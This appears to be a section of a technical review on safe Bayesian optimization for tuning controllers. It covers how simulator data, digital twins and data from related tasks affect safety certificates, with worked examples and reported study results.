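The test system was a cart that moves along a track to keep a pole upright. Marco and colleagues tuned two parameters that determine the four feedback gains of its controller. Each trial was 30 seconds of balancing, and the objective penalized both deviations from upright and motor effort. They used the manufacturer's model as the simulator.

In the run described in detail, the algorithm began with a series of simulations, which identified regions of unstable controllers without any trials on the real system. It used the real system at steps 10 and 14 and then stopped. The final controller had a cost of 0.0194.

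Over ten runs, the method needed an average of 2.7 real trials and 11.9 simulations, while entropy search without a simulator needed 3.5 real trials. Including simulation time, the method saved about 12 seconds out of 105. Its controllers also had a 33% lower cost on average, probably mostly because the search without a simulator failed to find a stabilising controller in four of its ten runs. Each failure counted as a cost of 0.06, about three times that of a good controller. With ten runs per method on one machine, the average saving is only a rough estimate.

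The experiment allowed unstable controllers. When a trial exceeded the limits on the cart's motion or the motor voltage, the system switched back to a stable but poor controller, and the algorithm recorded a fixed cost of 0.06, or 0.04 for a simulation. The prior mean had the same values, so the model treated an untested controller as unstable until new data changed its prediction. This steers the search away from bad trials without ruling them out, which was acceptable for a cart with a backup controller but would not be for an arm that could wear out its bearings before anyone stopped it.

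### What a safe version changes

For the robot arm, write the vibration margin as h(x) = h_sim(x) + h_err(x), with the same kernel as before. Simulations may go to any gain, including gains that would damage the arm. Real trials must stay inside a safe set that the algorithm computes for the real system, with δ = 1:

$$\mu(x,1) - \beta\,\sigma(x,1) \ge 0$$

The interval for δ = 0 describes only the simulator's output, so it cannot be used to certify a gain as safe on the real system. Increasing the effort t for real trials would not replace the safety constraint, because it penalizes safe and unsafe real trials equally.

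Simulation alone cannot reduce the variance of h at a gain x below the error variance k_err(x, x). Even if the simulator has run at every gain, so that h_sim is known exactly, the error remains unknown until the real arm moves. Once h_sim is known, the model is the same as an ordinary GP with the simulator's output as its prior mean and k_err as its kernel. If the simulator is optimistic, the model can therefore certify a gain before any real trial, as with any optimistic prior mean.

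Suppose the simulator returns h = 0.7 at a new gain, the assumed error has mean 0 and variance 0.1, and β = 2. The standard deviation is 0.316, so the lower bound is 0.7 − 2 × 0.316, or about 0.07. This is above zero, so the algorithm certifies the gain as safe, although the arm has never run near it. Under the assumed error model, the gain has a 1.3% chance of being unsafe. If the error variance is really 0.5, the chance is about 16%. The table also covers a simulator that overstates h by 0.3 on average.

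| True simulator error | Chance that the gain is unsafe | Simulated h needed to certify it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 0.1 (as assumed) | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Mean 0, variance 0.5 | 16% | 1.41 |
| Mean −0.3, variance 0.1 | 10% | 0.93 |
| Mean −0.3, variance 0.5 | 29% | 1.71 |

With β = 3 the lower bound would be −0.25, and the algorithm would reject the gain. The bound of 0.07 holds with certainty if the norm of the simulator's error under k_err is at most 2, because the error then can't exceed two standard deviations at any gain. A good simulator makes this norm small, but the norm is as hard to calculate as B.

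Real trials improve the estimate near the gains tested. Suppose the arm runs at its factory gain and h is 0.3 lower than in the simulation. At a new gain one lengthscale of k_err away, the expected error becomes −0.18 and the standard deviation falls to 0.25. The lower bound there falls only slightly, from 0.07 to 0.02, because the reduced uncertainty almost offsets the correction for the simulator's overestimate of h.

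One such trial is poor evidence about the error variance. If the true variance is 0.5, a single comparison of arm and simulator favours 0.5 over 0.1 only 53% of the time, while ten independent comparisons favour it about 95% of the time. The comparisons are independent only if the gains are several lengthscales apart, but the first real trials of a safe search are usually close together.

A simulator can also certify a safe region that the search could not reach step by step from the seed. If the simulator returns h = −0.5 at one gain and h = 0.9 at a much higher one, the lower bound at the higher gain is 0.27. The arm could then run there without having run at the gains in between. This can lead to a better controller, but the certificate relies entirely on the error model, because there are no real readings nearby to correct that model.

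An error model that helps to find the optimum may be useless for certifying that settings are safe. In the cart-pole experiment, the error variance was 24 times the variance of the simulated part, so a simulation could remove only 4% of the prior variance of the real cost. Simulations still helped because they shifted the predicted mean. But with the cost of 0.06 as a safety limit and β still at 2, a simulation could certify a controller only if the controller's simulated cost were below 0.001. By comparison, the final controller's cost on the real system was 0.0194.

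### Where the simulator's error is large

The standard model assumes that the simulator's error has a mean of 0 and the same variance at every setting. Marco and colleagues kept the constant variance but gave the error a prior mean of 0.02, because their simulations produced systematically lower costs than the real cart.

A constant variance describes a simulator's error poorly when the machine is near instability. For example, suppose an arm's joint moves at a speed equal to the gain times the position error, and the controller receives the position after a short delay. This loop becomes unstable when the gain multiplied by the delay exceeds π/2. If the true delay is 10 milliseconds, the highest stable gain is 157 per second, but a simulator with a delay of 5 milliseconds predicts stable behaviour up to 314. At gains below 36, neither the real arm nor the simulated one oscillates, so a vibration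 sensor would detect no difference between them. Between 157 and 314, the simulated arm settles while the real arm shakes more and more strongly.

Estimating the error variance from trials at the low gains would give a value of almost 0. The safe set would then extend almost to 314, twice what the arm can tolerate. As with refitting the lengthscale, the safe readings would support the same assumption that causes the violation.

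Studies of other systems found similar behaviour. Zhao, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, tuned the steering controller of a car that drives close to the limit of its tyres' grip. In simulation, a 3% change in one tyre parameter moved the best value of one controller parameter from 0.03 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small modelling errors can therefore greatly change the best controller settings near that limit.

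Mendez, Schena and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification*, studied a digital twin, which is a simulator that engineers keep updating with measurements from the system it copies. Here the system was itself a simulation of a simplified wind farm with three energy-extracting devices in a row, and the researchers deliberately left one of its mechanisms out of the twin. They fitted the twin's six parameters to 50 runs under a constant command. These runs contained practically no information about four of the parameters, and more runs of the same kind would not have helped. The fitted twin predicted the constant-command runs about as well as a twin they later fitted to more varied data. When the command varied, its prediction error was almost five times as large.

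The twin's error also depended on the setting. At the settings it predicted to be best, the twin overestimated performance by 31%, mostly because it omitted power loss at devices further downstream. The typical overestimate fell from 22.5 to about 18 points as one search moved to other settings, although the twin had not changed.

There are several ways to allow for such errors:

- Give the error a negative mean in the safety model, so that the simulator counts as optimistic until real trials show otherwise.
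- Let the error variance grow towards the simulator's own stability limit.
- Run the simulator with every plausible delay and use the lowest h.
- Set the error variance so high that a simulation cannot certify a gain by itself.

The last option does not require the engineer to guess where the simulator fails. If the highest simulated h is 1 and β = 2, an error variance above 0.25 ensures that the search certifies a gain only after a real trial nearby. A short lengthscale is again the cautious choice. The simulator still saves trials. With an error variance of 0.25 and one noise-free trial that agrees with the simulator, the search can certify a gain with a simulated h of 0.7 at a distance of up to 0.82 lengthscales of k_err. Without a simulator, with a prior mean of 0 and a kernel variance of 1, the search can use a noise-free reading of h = 1 to certify gains up to 0.47 of h's own lengthscales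 away. The advantage is greater if the error varies more slowly than h itself, as it should when the simulator captures the main physics.

### Tuning with digital twins

The review by Stenger and colleagues lists seven studies under multi-fidelity optimization, which combines sources that differ in accuracy and in the resources they require. These studies include the cart-pole experiment and a method by Nobar and colleagues for tuning controllers with a digital twin. The review names only one study that could count as both multi-fidelity and safe, by Lübsen and colleagues, whose method, SaMSBO, also uses simulators. Recent work on simulators and twins has mostly aimed to reduce the number of trials.

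Zhao and colleagues tuned six parameters of a Volkswagen Golf's steering controller on an oval test track. They followed the car industry's usual practice of finishing simulations before road tests begin, so their algorithm, unlike that of Marco and colleagues, could not go back to the simulator. They used the model with the factor ρ and data from 80 simulation runs, half of which covered the parameter range broadly while the other half searched for the optimum.

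Using simulated data, the method found its best setting in the first of 17 trials on the real car. That setting had a cost of 0.258, compared with 0.351 for the controller that engineers had tuned by hand and 0.282 for the best controller from the simulations. The researchers did not repeat the road tests without simulated data, so the study does not show how many real trials the data saved. In a separate comparison done entirely in simulation, with a perturbed vehicle model as the simulator, the method came close to the optimum within 10 trials and clearly outperformed an ordinary GP. It still outperformed the GP, by a smaller margin, when the tyre parameter was wrong by 10%.

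The car failed to complete the lap in five of the 17 road trials (4, 5, 7, 10 and 11). The algorithm gave each failure a fixed cost of 1 and continued. The researchers therefore observed safety but did not enforce it, and they plan to use safe Bayesian optimization in later work. All five failures came after the first trial, which had already produced the best controller. A method that only had to improve on the manual tuning could have stopped after that trial, but nobody could have known then that the other 16 would bring no improvement.

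Mendez and colleagues ran a much longer search, with 500 trials and 13 parameters. Their model predicts the measured performance as an offset plus a slope times the twin's prediction, with a GP for the remaining error. The data determine the slope, so the twin has less influence if its predictions match the measurements poorly. The search began in a region around the setting that performed best in the twin.

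After the first 50 trials, the searches with a twin had reached a performance of about 93.7, and those without had reached 77.0. When the region stayed fixed, the searches without a twin caught up after 250 to 350 trials and finished ahead, at 97.9 and 99.6, compared with about 96 for those with one. When the algorithm could widen the region as good results appeared near its edge, the searches with a twin finished between 100.1 and 102.3. Preparing the twin took 60 additional trials, but the version that kept updating its twin had about the same lead when its performance after 440 trials was compared with that of the searches without a twin after 500. The twin's errors did lasting harm only when the algorithm had to stay in the fixed region.

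The search had no safety constraint. Its widening rule doubles the region's width in one direction without checking whether the new settings are safe, which would be dangerous under a safety constraint. A safe search could use such a region only to choose where to look within the safe set.

Updating the twin during the search reduced its typical overestimate from 22.5 to 4.3 points. Final performance was still slightly lower than with the unchanged twin, probably because the updated twin still ranked the best settings incorrectly. Finding the optimum requires only a correct ranking, but certifying a setting as safe depends on the value of h itself. Updates that remove an overestimate may therefore be more useful in a safety model than they were here.

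| Study | Real system | Real trials | Trials without a simulator | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marco and colleagues | Cart-pole | 2.7 on average | 3.5 on average | Penalty and backup controller |
| Zhao and colleagues | Car on a test track | 17 | Not tested on the car | Five failed laps, each with a penalty |
| Mendez and colleagues | Simulated wind farm | 500, plus 60 in preparation | 500, with lower final performance | No constraint |

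None of the three studies enforced safety on real trials. Their results show that simulators can save trials or improve the outcome, but give little evidence of how much of this benefit would remain if every real trial had to pass a safety check.

### Constrained methods that permit unsafe trials

Some multi-fidelity methods apply constraints only to the final result. *MF-SCBO* (2026), by Palazzolo, Binois and Giraldi, is designed for problems with up to 100 parameters. It searches a small region around the best setting so far and draws random functions from the GPs for the objective and the constraints. It uses these to select the best candidate that appears to satisfy the constraints. If no candidate does, it evaluates the one with the smallest predicted violation. A safe method would instead have to stay at a certified setting.

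MF-SCBO also assumes that the constraint is the same at every fidelity. For the robot arm, the simulated vibration would equal the real vibration, so the error term in the safety model would be 0. This assumption is reasonable when all the sources are computer simulations and each calculates the constraint exactly, as it might for a geometric limit. When the most accurate source is a physical machine, the assumption removes the protection that a safe search needs.

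Stenger and colleagues describe two further types of method that permit unsafe trials. One allows a limited number of failures during the search, which puts it between constrained and safe optimization. The other deals with crashes, where the trial stops early and the only information it returns is that it failed. The simplest way to record a crash is to assign it a fixed penalty, as in the cart-pole and car experiments. Stenger and colleagues note that choosing the penalty can take considerable expertise, because a sudden jump in cost between successful and failed trials is hard for a GP to model.

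These methods suit machines whose failures do little harm, such as a cart with a backup controller. A simulator makes the methods more attractive because many of the failures can happen in simulation. To use one of them on a machine whose failures do serious harm, an engineer would have to add the safe set for δ = 1 and an error variance large enough to cover the simulator's errors near the limit.

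## Using data from a related task

Suppose a company that builds robot arms kept the tuning records for last year's arm, including which gains the engineers tried and how strongly the arm vibrated at each. The new arm has a different motor and a lighter gripper, so its vibration limit will differ, but probably not by much. Unlike a simulator, the records can't provide results for new gains, because last year's arm is now in a customer's factory. *Provable Accelerated Bayesian Optimization with Knowledge Transfer* (2025) studies how to use a fixed source dataset to speed up ordinary Bayesian optimization on a single target task. The company's records may also cover only gains that were safe for the old arm, because its engineers were trying not to damage it.

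### One GP for two tasks

A multi-task GP treats the task as an extra input. It models h(x, t), where t is 0 for last year's arm and 1 for the new one. The most common choice is a separable kernel, which multiplies a covariance between tasks by an ordinary kernel between settings:

$$k\big((x,t),(x',t')\big) = \Sigma_{t,t'}\,k(x,x'), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & r \\ r & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

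Here r is the task correlation, for two tasks whose safety functions vary by the same amount. The rest of the calculation does not change. The readings from both arms go into one vector, their kernel values go into one large matrix, and the usual posterior formulas give a mean and a standard deviation for the new arm. *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler, 2023) notes that when r = 0, the parts of the matrix that link the tasks are zero, so the model splits into independent GPs.

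Suppose the kernel variance is 1, the prior mean is 0, and the old arm gives a noise-free reading of h = 1 at some gain. If the correlation between the arms is r, the posterior for the new arm at that gain has mean r and standard deviation √(1 − r²). With β = 2, the lower bound is 0.9 − 0.87 = 0.03 for r = 0.9, so the algorithm certifies the gain as safe. For r = 0.8 the bound is −0.4, and the gain is not certified. The bound is zero at r = 0.894, or at r = 0.949 if β = 3. More readings from the old arm would not help at this gain, because under a separable kernel a noise-free reading at x already provides everything the old arm can contribute to the prediction at x. Only readings from the new arm can reduce the uncertainty that remains there.

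In the separable model, the new arm's h equals r times the old arm's h plus an independent function with variance 1 − r² and the same lengthscale. This ties the difference between the arms to the lengthscale of h, although two similar machines may well differ by something that changes much more slowly. The hierarchical form removes this restriction by setting the target equal to the source plus a difference with its own kernel, as in the simulator model above. A more flexible alternative, the linear model of coregionalization, adds up several separable kernels, each with its own task matrix.

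Tighineanu, Reiss and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Learning with Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization*, worked out what the hierarchical form implies for the target. Once the model contains the source data, the target's prior mean is the source's posterior mean, and its prior kernel is the kernel of the difference plus the source's posterior covariance. For a gain x with no readings from the new arm nearby, the lower bound is therefore

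$$m_{\text{src}}(x) - \beta\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{src}}^2(x) + \kappa_{\text{diff}}^2}$$

where m_src and σ_src are the source's posterior mean and standard deviation, and κ²_diff is the variance of the difference.

A method that needs less computation keeps the source model's mean but drops σ_src. Tighineanu and colleagues illustrate the problem with source data that cover only the left half of the range. On the right half, where the source model is uncertain, this method's intervals are too narrow. In a safety model, these intervals would enlarge the safe set at gains where the old arm never ran.

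In their benchmarks, which had no safety constraint, models fitted jointly to source and target data did best when source data were scarce, and all the methods performed similarly when source data were plentiful. With a single source, the most flexible models did worse than the simpler joint ones, probably because they had too many parameters to fit. Every version needs an estimate of how closely the tasks agree, and *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2026) explains that this is hard to obtain from a few readings.

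### Transfer between flying speeds

Berkenkamp and colleagues used an early form of this transfer in their quadrotor experiments, with flying speed in place of the task index. They multiplied the kernel over controller parameters by a kernel over speed, assuming that a controller behaves similarly at similar speeds. They first tuned the controller on a circular path at 1 metre per second. They then raised the speed to the highest value at which they could use the model to certify at least one controller as safe, continued tuning there, and repeated the process.

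The quadrotor reached 1.8 metres per second this way, but above that speed it could no longer stay within the limit on tracking error. Aggressive controller settings worked best at 1 metre per second but became unsafe at higher speeds, where gentler ones were better. The safety proof covers this procedure as long as each new speed has at least one certified controller. If a speed has none, the algorithm has to stop and ask an expert.

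Speed varies continuously, so it could be raised in small steps, each supported by the flights just completed at a slightly lower speed. But no intermediate arms exist between last year's model and this year's, so the transfer has to happen in one step.

### Why a single-task search stays near its data

The theory for that harder case comes from Li, Dünnbier and colleagues, in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*. They first asked how far from its own data a single-task GP can certify a setting. Suppose the search has N readings with noise standard deviation s, scaled so that their mean square is at most 1, and the kernel value between a candidate x and every tested setting is at most c. With a prior mean of 0, each reading can then raise the posterior mean at x by only a limited amount, and together they can reduce the variance by only a limited amount:

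$$\mu(x) \le \frac{Nc}{s^2}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) \ge \kappa^2 - \frac{Nc^2}{s^2}$$

The algorithm certifies x only if μ(x) is at least β times σ(x). For the usual kernels, c shrinks towards 0 with distance, so beyond some distance the condition fails whatever the readings were, provided that the prior mean cannot certify a setting by itself.

Their example has ten readings, s = 0.1, κ = 1 and β = 2. The condition fails once c is below 0.002, which happens at a distance of 0.56 with their kernel and a fitted lengthscale of 0.126. The search therefore cannot enter the function's second safe region, which is more than 0.7 away.

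This limit grows with N. By the same formula, about 80 readings would push it out to 0.7, so the theorem alone does not rule out reaching the second region in a long run. But the formula overestimates how far the search can reach, because it treats every reading as if it were at the point closest to the candidate and as if no two readings repeated the same information. Li and colleagues found that the region a GP certifies in practice is smaller than the limit allows. The search usually stays in the region where it started.

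The robot arm could have a separate safe region above a resonance. It may shake badly at gains between 3 and 4 but run smoothly at 5. A search that starts at gain 1 would stop just below 3, even if the best gain is 5.

### Reaching a separate region with source data

If last year's engineers also ran the old arm at gain 5, the source's posterior mean is high there and its standard deviation is low. The lower bound for the new arm can then be positive at gain 5, even though the new arm has never run above gain 3. In the example from Li and colleagues, the target and source functions share a rapidly oscillating term and differ only in a slow one, which is x²/3 for the target and sin(x²) for the source. Source readings on both sides of the gap were enough for the multi-task GP to certify the second region as safe.

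Safe transfer active learning fits one multi-task GP for the function to be learned and one for each safety function, then computes the safe set for the target. It runs the trial in the safe set with the highest model uncertainty, adds the result to its data and repeats. Active learning aims for an accurate model of a function over the whole safe area, not for the best setting.

### Precomputing the source part

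Source data add computation to every model fit. A GP prediction requires factorizing the kernel matrix, which takes on the order of (N_src + N)³ operations for N_src source readings and N target readings. The algorithm refits the model many times, and the machine is idle during each fit.

The standard method, Cholesky factorization, writes the matrix as a lower triangular matrix times its own transpose. If the source readings come first, the top left block of the triangular matrix depends only on the source data and the source parameters. Li and colleagues therefore fit the source parameters once, freeze them, and compute this block once. Each later fit only has to fill in the rest:

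$$(N_{\text{src}}+N)^3 \;\longrightarrow\; N_{\text{src}}^2 N + N_{\text{src}} N^2 + N^3$$

With 500 source readings and 120 target readings, the number of operations falls from about 240 million to about 40 million. It still grows with the cube of the number of target readings, but there are few of them.

The method needs a kernel whose source parameters can be fitted from source data alone. The hierarchical form allows this because the difference between the tasks has its own kernel. The linear model of coregionalization does not, because what the tasks share cannot be separated from what is specific to the source using source data alone, and training can become unstable.

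Freezing has another drawback, which Tighineanu and colleagues note for their similar method. If the source model is misspecified, target data cannot correct it. A source lengthscale that is too long stays too long, however many readings from the new arm contradict it. On the other hand, source data that include failures may give a better lengthscale than readings from a cautious, safe search. A simulator can supply such data, but the records of a carefully tuned arm probably cannot.

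### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues tested the method on six pairs of tasks. Two pairs are random functions drawn from a multi-task GP. Two more use the standard test functions Branin and Hartmann, whose constants the researchers varied to create the source task. The last two use engine measurements. In the first, both tasks come from one prototype under different conditions, and the temperature must stay below a limit while the algorithm learns the engine's roughness. In the second, the source and target are two related engines, and the algorithm learns hydrocarbon emissions within a temperature range. The algorithm chose from recorded or interpolated measurements, so no engine ran during the experiments.

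| Task pair | Inputs | Source readings | Target readings at the start | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random functions, one input | 1 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Random functions, two inputs | 2 | 250 | 20 | 100 |
| Branin | 2 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Hartmann | 3 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| One engine, two conditions | 2 | 500 | 20 | 100 |
| Two engines | 13 | 500 | 20 | 200 |

All methods used β = 2, which allows a 2.3% chance of a violation per trial if the model is right. The next table compares the hierarchical transfer model with safe active learning that uses no source data. "Regions" is the average number of separate safe regions in which a method ran at least one trial. The researchers could count these only for the first three pairs. Fitting time is for the last fit of the run, in seconds.

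| Task pair | Regions: no source | Regions: transfer | Unsafe trials: no source | Unsafe trials: transfer | Fitting time: no source | Fitting time: transfer, precomputed | Fitting time: transfer, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random functions, one input | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 6.9 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Random functions, two inputs | 1.3 | 2.8 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 8.0 | 10.7 | 39.3 |
| Branin | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0% | 0.1% | 4.7 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
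| Hartmann | – | – | 3.4% | 2.8% | 4.1 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| One engine, two conditions | – | – | 0% | 0% | 4.7 | 9.6 | 125 |
| Two engines | – | – | 4.6% | 6.4% | 10.5 | 18.5 | 503 |

The regions and unsafe trials in the transfer columns are for the precomputed version. The full version, which refits all parameters every time, found about as many regions, but precomputation cut the fitting time on the engine data by factors of 13 and 27. These speedups are larger than expected from the operation count, probably because the precomputed version also has fewer parameters to fit.

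Transfer also enlarged the safe area found. On the first three pairs, the search without source data missed whole regions of the safe area. On Hartmann and the single engine, it eventually covered the entire safe area but needed more trials than the transfer methods. On the two engines, the hierarchical models covered the safe area in far fewer trials than the search without source data, although their final emissions predictions were no more accurate.

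With 13 inputs, the linear model of coregionalization was overconfident about safety until its second refit, after 100 trials. Of its trials, 9.0% were unsafe, and its last fit took more than an hour. Li and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to overfitting, because this model has more parameters. They also tested the meta-learned prior of Rothfuss and colleagues. With that prior, 23.5% of trials on the two engines were unsafe, and the search rarely left the starting region on the first three pairs. The prior was learned from only one source task, and the method is designed for many more.

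Several features of the tests favoured transfer. For the first three pairs, the researchers kept only functions whose target had at least two separate safe regions, each overlapping a region that was safe in the source. There was therefore always another safe region to find, and the source data always gave evidence of it. The random functions were drawn from a multi-task GP. For the single engine, one multi-task GP fitted to both datasets interpolated the measurements and supplied the "true" values of source and target. The models therefore matched the test problems unusually well. However, the filter did not remove regions that were safe only in the source, so misleading source data could still cause violations.

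Li and colleagues conclude that transfer kept safety at a level comparable to the search without source data. This is fair on average, since the share of unsafe trials rose on three pairs, fell on two and stayed at 0 on one. On the two engines, however, 6.4% of the 200 trials with transfer were unsafe, or about 13 per run. This is nearly three times the intended rate, and the search without source data had about nine. An engine on a test bench might tolerate this many violations, but a robot arm that breaks at the first one would not.

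The results carry over to Bayesian optimization only in part. The distance limit depends on the safe set, not on the rule for choosing trials, so it holds for SafeOpt too. The multi-task model and the precomputation can be used unchanged, and Li and colleagues note that SafeOpt's selection rule could replace theirs. The savings may differ, because active learning benefits from every new region, while an optimizer benefits only if a new region contains a better setting than its starting point. The share of unsafe trials may also differ, because an optimizer concentrates its trials where it expects the best performance, which for a robot arm is often near the vibration limit.

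### The largest gain and the largest exposure

Source data are most valuable in a region that measurements on the target alone could never certify as safe. The first trial there relies entirely on the model of the difference between the two systems, as it does in a region that only a simulator certifies.

A reading on the new machine barely changes the safety judgement at gains far from where it was taken. Suppose the old arm's data give h = 0.6 with near certainty at every gain of interest, and the difference between the arms has mean 0 and variance 0.05. With β = 2, the lower bound before any trial is 0.15 everywhere. The new arm then runs at its factory gain and returns h = 0.1, which is 0.5 below the old arm's value and more than two standard deviations below the prediction. The table gives the new predictions at increasing distances from that gain, measured in lengthscales of the difference.

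| Distance from the trial | Predicted h | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | Admitted |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.05 | Excluded |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.06 | Excluded |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | Admitted |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.15 | Admitted |

The bad reading excludes the gains next to it and leaves the distant ones in the safe set. An engineer would conclude instead that the two arms are less alike than expected and that the old records should be trusted less everywhere. A GP with fixed parameters can't make that adjustment. Refitting the parameters can help here, because the variance that best explains a discrepancy of 0.5 is 0.25, and the lower bound at distant gains would then be −0.4. But refitting makes matters worse if the two arms differ only at high gains, as the real arm and the simulator with the wrong delay did.

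The selection rule increases the risk from a mismatch. SafeOpt and the rule of Li and colleagues both favour uncertain settings, and the most uncertain admitted gains in the table are the distant ones. The algorithm is therefore likely to try a distant gain early, before it has collected many readings that could reveal a mismatch.

The average share of unsafe trials is a poor measure of this risk. A run of 100 trials may contain only one or two jumps to a new region, and after a successful jump the new readings make later trials there about as safe as those near the seed. If half of all jumps failed, the share of unsafe trials would rise by only about one percentage point. Li and colleagues report unsafe trials for the whole run, so the failure rate of jumps can't be worked out from their figures.

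An engineer could remove this risk by assuming a high variance for the difference between the tasks, as with a simulator, but would then lose the chance of reaching separate regions. Keeping that chance means accepting at least one trial per region based on the source data alone. The engineer can still make that trial less dangerous, for example by choosing the gain with the highest lower bound instead of the most uncertain one, by running the arm briefly at low load, or by asking a person to approve the trial.

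### Sharing data between antennas

Tuning a mobile network involves many similar tasks, because an operator has to set the tilt and beamwidth of every antenna. Measuring the effect of one setting can take a day. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) presents CoSBO, a method developed at Ericsson Research that starts the search for one antenna with data from another. The objective for tilt is the average data rate per user. The safety function counts the users who receive an acceptable signal, so an unsafe trial leaves people without coverage.

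The method has to choose a similar antenna before it has any data on the parameter it is about to tune. It gets around this by comparing antennas on a different parameter:

1. When tuning tilt, it takes the models of performance against beamwidth that already exist for the new antenna and for the candidates, and computes the correlation between them.
2. It picks the candidate with the highest correlation, the collaborator.
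3. It adds the ten most correlated points from the collaborator's tilt data to the new antenna's models of the objective and the safety function. Each point carries the correlation as a context value, while the new antenna's own readings carry the value 1.
4. It runs SafeOpt-MC, the version of SafeOpt with several safety functions that Berkenkamp and colleagues developed.

The context value plays the same role as speed did for the quadrotor. The further it is from 1, the less the collaborator's data narrow the new antenna's intervals, by an amount that depends on the kernel over contexts. If that kernel is the squared exponential with lengthscale 1 that Castell Blasco and Bouton list for their GPs, a measured correlation of 0.15 becomes a task correlation of exp(−0.85²/2), or about 0.70, so data from a nearly unrelated antenna would still have considerable influence.

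The researchers tested CoSBO on 15 simulated networks, made from five artificial city maps at three traffic levels, and repeated each search from ten different safe settings. With the best collaborator, CoSBO found the best tilt about seven trials earlier than SafeOpt-MC, which would be about a week in a live network. For beamwidth, it was ahead on average in the early trials, but the results of the two methods overlapped widely. When the researchers picked the least similar collaborators, with average correlations of 0.39 for beamwidth and 0.15 for tilt, CoSBO performed about as well as SafeOpt-MC, so the poor source data neither helped nor visibly harmed the search.

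The closest match for a network may have been the same map at another traffic level, and most operators could not count on having data from such a similar network. The researchers also scaled all values with the true minimum and maximum of each function, which they knew only because the networks were simulated. In a live network these would have to be estimated, and an error in the scaling would shift the safety limit.

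Castell Blasco and Bouton give less evidence for safety than for speed. They describe the method as safe but do not report how many trials were unsafe, with either good or poor collaborators. In one example, the collaborator's data created three separate safe regions for the beamwidth, and the algorithm explored all of them. Moving between separate regions in this way relies on the collaborator's data alone. As written, their confidence intervals extend only 1.4 standard deviations to each side, so a setting at the edge of the safe set can have about an 8% chance of being unsafe even if the model is right. The algorithm also always uses the best available collaborator, even a poor one, because they leave a minimum correlation for using a collaborator to future work.

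## Estimating how much one task says about another

An engineer who reuses last year's records must choose a value for the task correlation r, usually without knowing the true one. Suppose the old arm gave a noise-free reading of h = 1.2 at a gain where the new arm has never run. Both safety functions have variance 1 and prior mean 0, and β = 2. The new arm's h at that gain then has mean 1.2r and standard deviation √(1 − r²). The table compares the assumed value of r with the true one.

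| | r = 0.9 (assumed) | r = 0.5 (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted h | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Lower bound | 0.21 | −1.13 |
| Chance of a violation | 0.7% | 24% |
| Decision | Admitted | Excluded |

The algorithm tries the gain because its model estimates the risk at about 1 in 150, but the real risk is about 1 in 4. An error in the other direction, assuming 0.5 when the true value is 0.9, only makes the search miss a gain it could have used.

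When there are plenty of noise-free source readings and none from the target, the algorithm certifies a gain if the source's h there is at least β√(1 − r²)/r, where r is the correlation. With β = 2, this threshold is 0.97 for r = 0.9, 1.5 for r = 0.8 and 3.5 for r = 0.5. Values of 3.5 standard deviations almost never occur, so a source with r = 0.5 certifies practically nothing by itself. The gain in the example passes only if r is above 0.857, so the estimate of r must be accurate enough to distinguish 0.8 from 0.9.

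Even with the exact correlation, a model can mispredict where the target peaks. *Out-Of-The-Loop Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Sutter, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies searches that can query only lower-fidelity sources, never the target. It proves that a separable multi-task GP with one source then predicts the target as a fixed multiple of the source. If the two functions peak at different settings, more source data will not lead the search to the target's peak. In a safety model with prior mean 0, this means that the new arm's predicted h crosses 0 at the same gains as the old arm's. If the new motor has shifted the resonance, no value of r moves the predicted limit, and only the width of the interval protects the arm.

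### Why a few readings do not settle the correlation

The usual method chooses the r that makes the readings from both tasks most probable. *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, by Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues at Meta, tests this method on a problem that should be easy. The source is a copy of the target with a different scale and offset, such as 1.7f − 4 for a target f, so the true correlation is exactly 1. The method still estimates r incorrectly, for two separate reasons.

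The first error comes from scaling the data. Tasks often have different units, so practitioners usually subtract each task's average and divide by its standard deviation before fitting the GP. They compute both from the same few readings they then transfer. With N source readings, the average is off by about 1/√N standard deviations, and the standard deviation has a relative error of about 1/√(2N). Hvarfner and colleagues show that the scale error passes into the estimated correlation at the same rate, so with 12 source readings the estimate is off by about 20%. In a one-dimensional example with five target and four source readings, the textbook model estimated a correlation of 0.88 instead of 1.

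Underestimating the correlation only slows a safe search. An error in the average is more dangerous, because the safety limit is a fixed level and a shift in the data moves readings across it. With 12 readings, the typical shift is 0.29 standard deviations. If a shift of this size raises the old arm's value from 0.91 to 1.2, the lower bound for r = 0.9 rises from −0.05 to 0.21 and the algorithm accepts the gain as safe. This error does not show up in the correlation, which ignores offsets. For example, an old arm whose vibration margin was larger by 0.5 at every gain has a correlation of 1 with the new one.

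The second error remains when the scaling is perfect. For N settings at which both tasks have a reading, the variance of the estimate r̂ is at least

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat r] \ge \frac{(1-r^2)^2}{N(1+r^2)}$$

If the true correlation between two tasks is 0.5 and eight settings have been tried on both, the standard error of the estimated correlation is at least 0.24. Reducing it to 0.1 takes at least 45 shared settings, which is more than most searches on a real machine can run.

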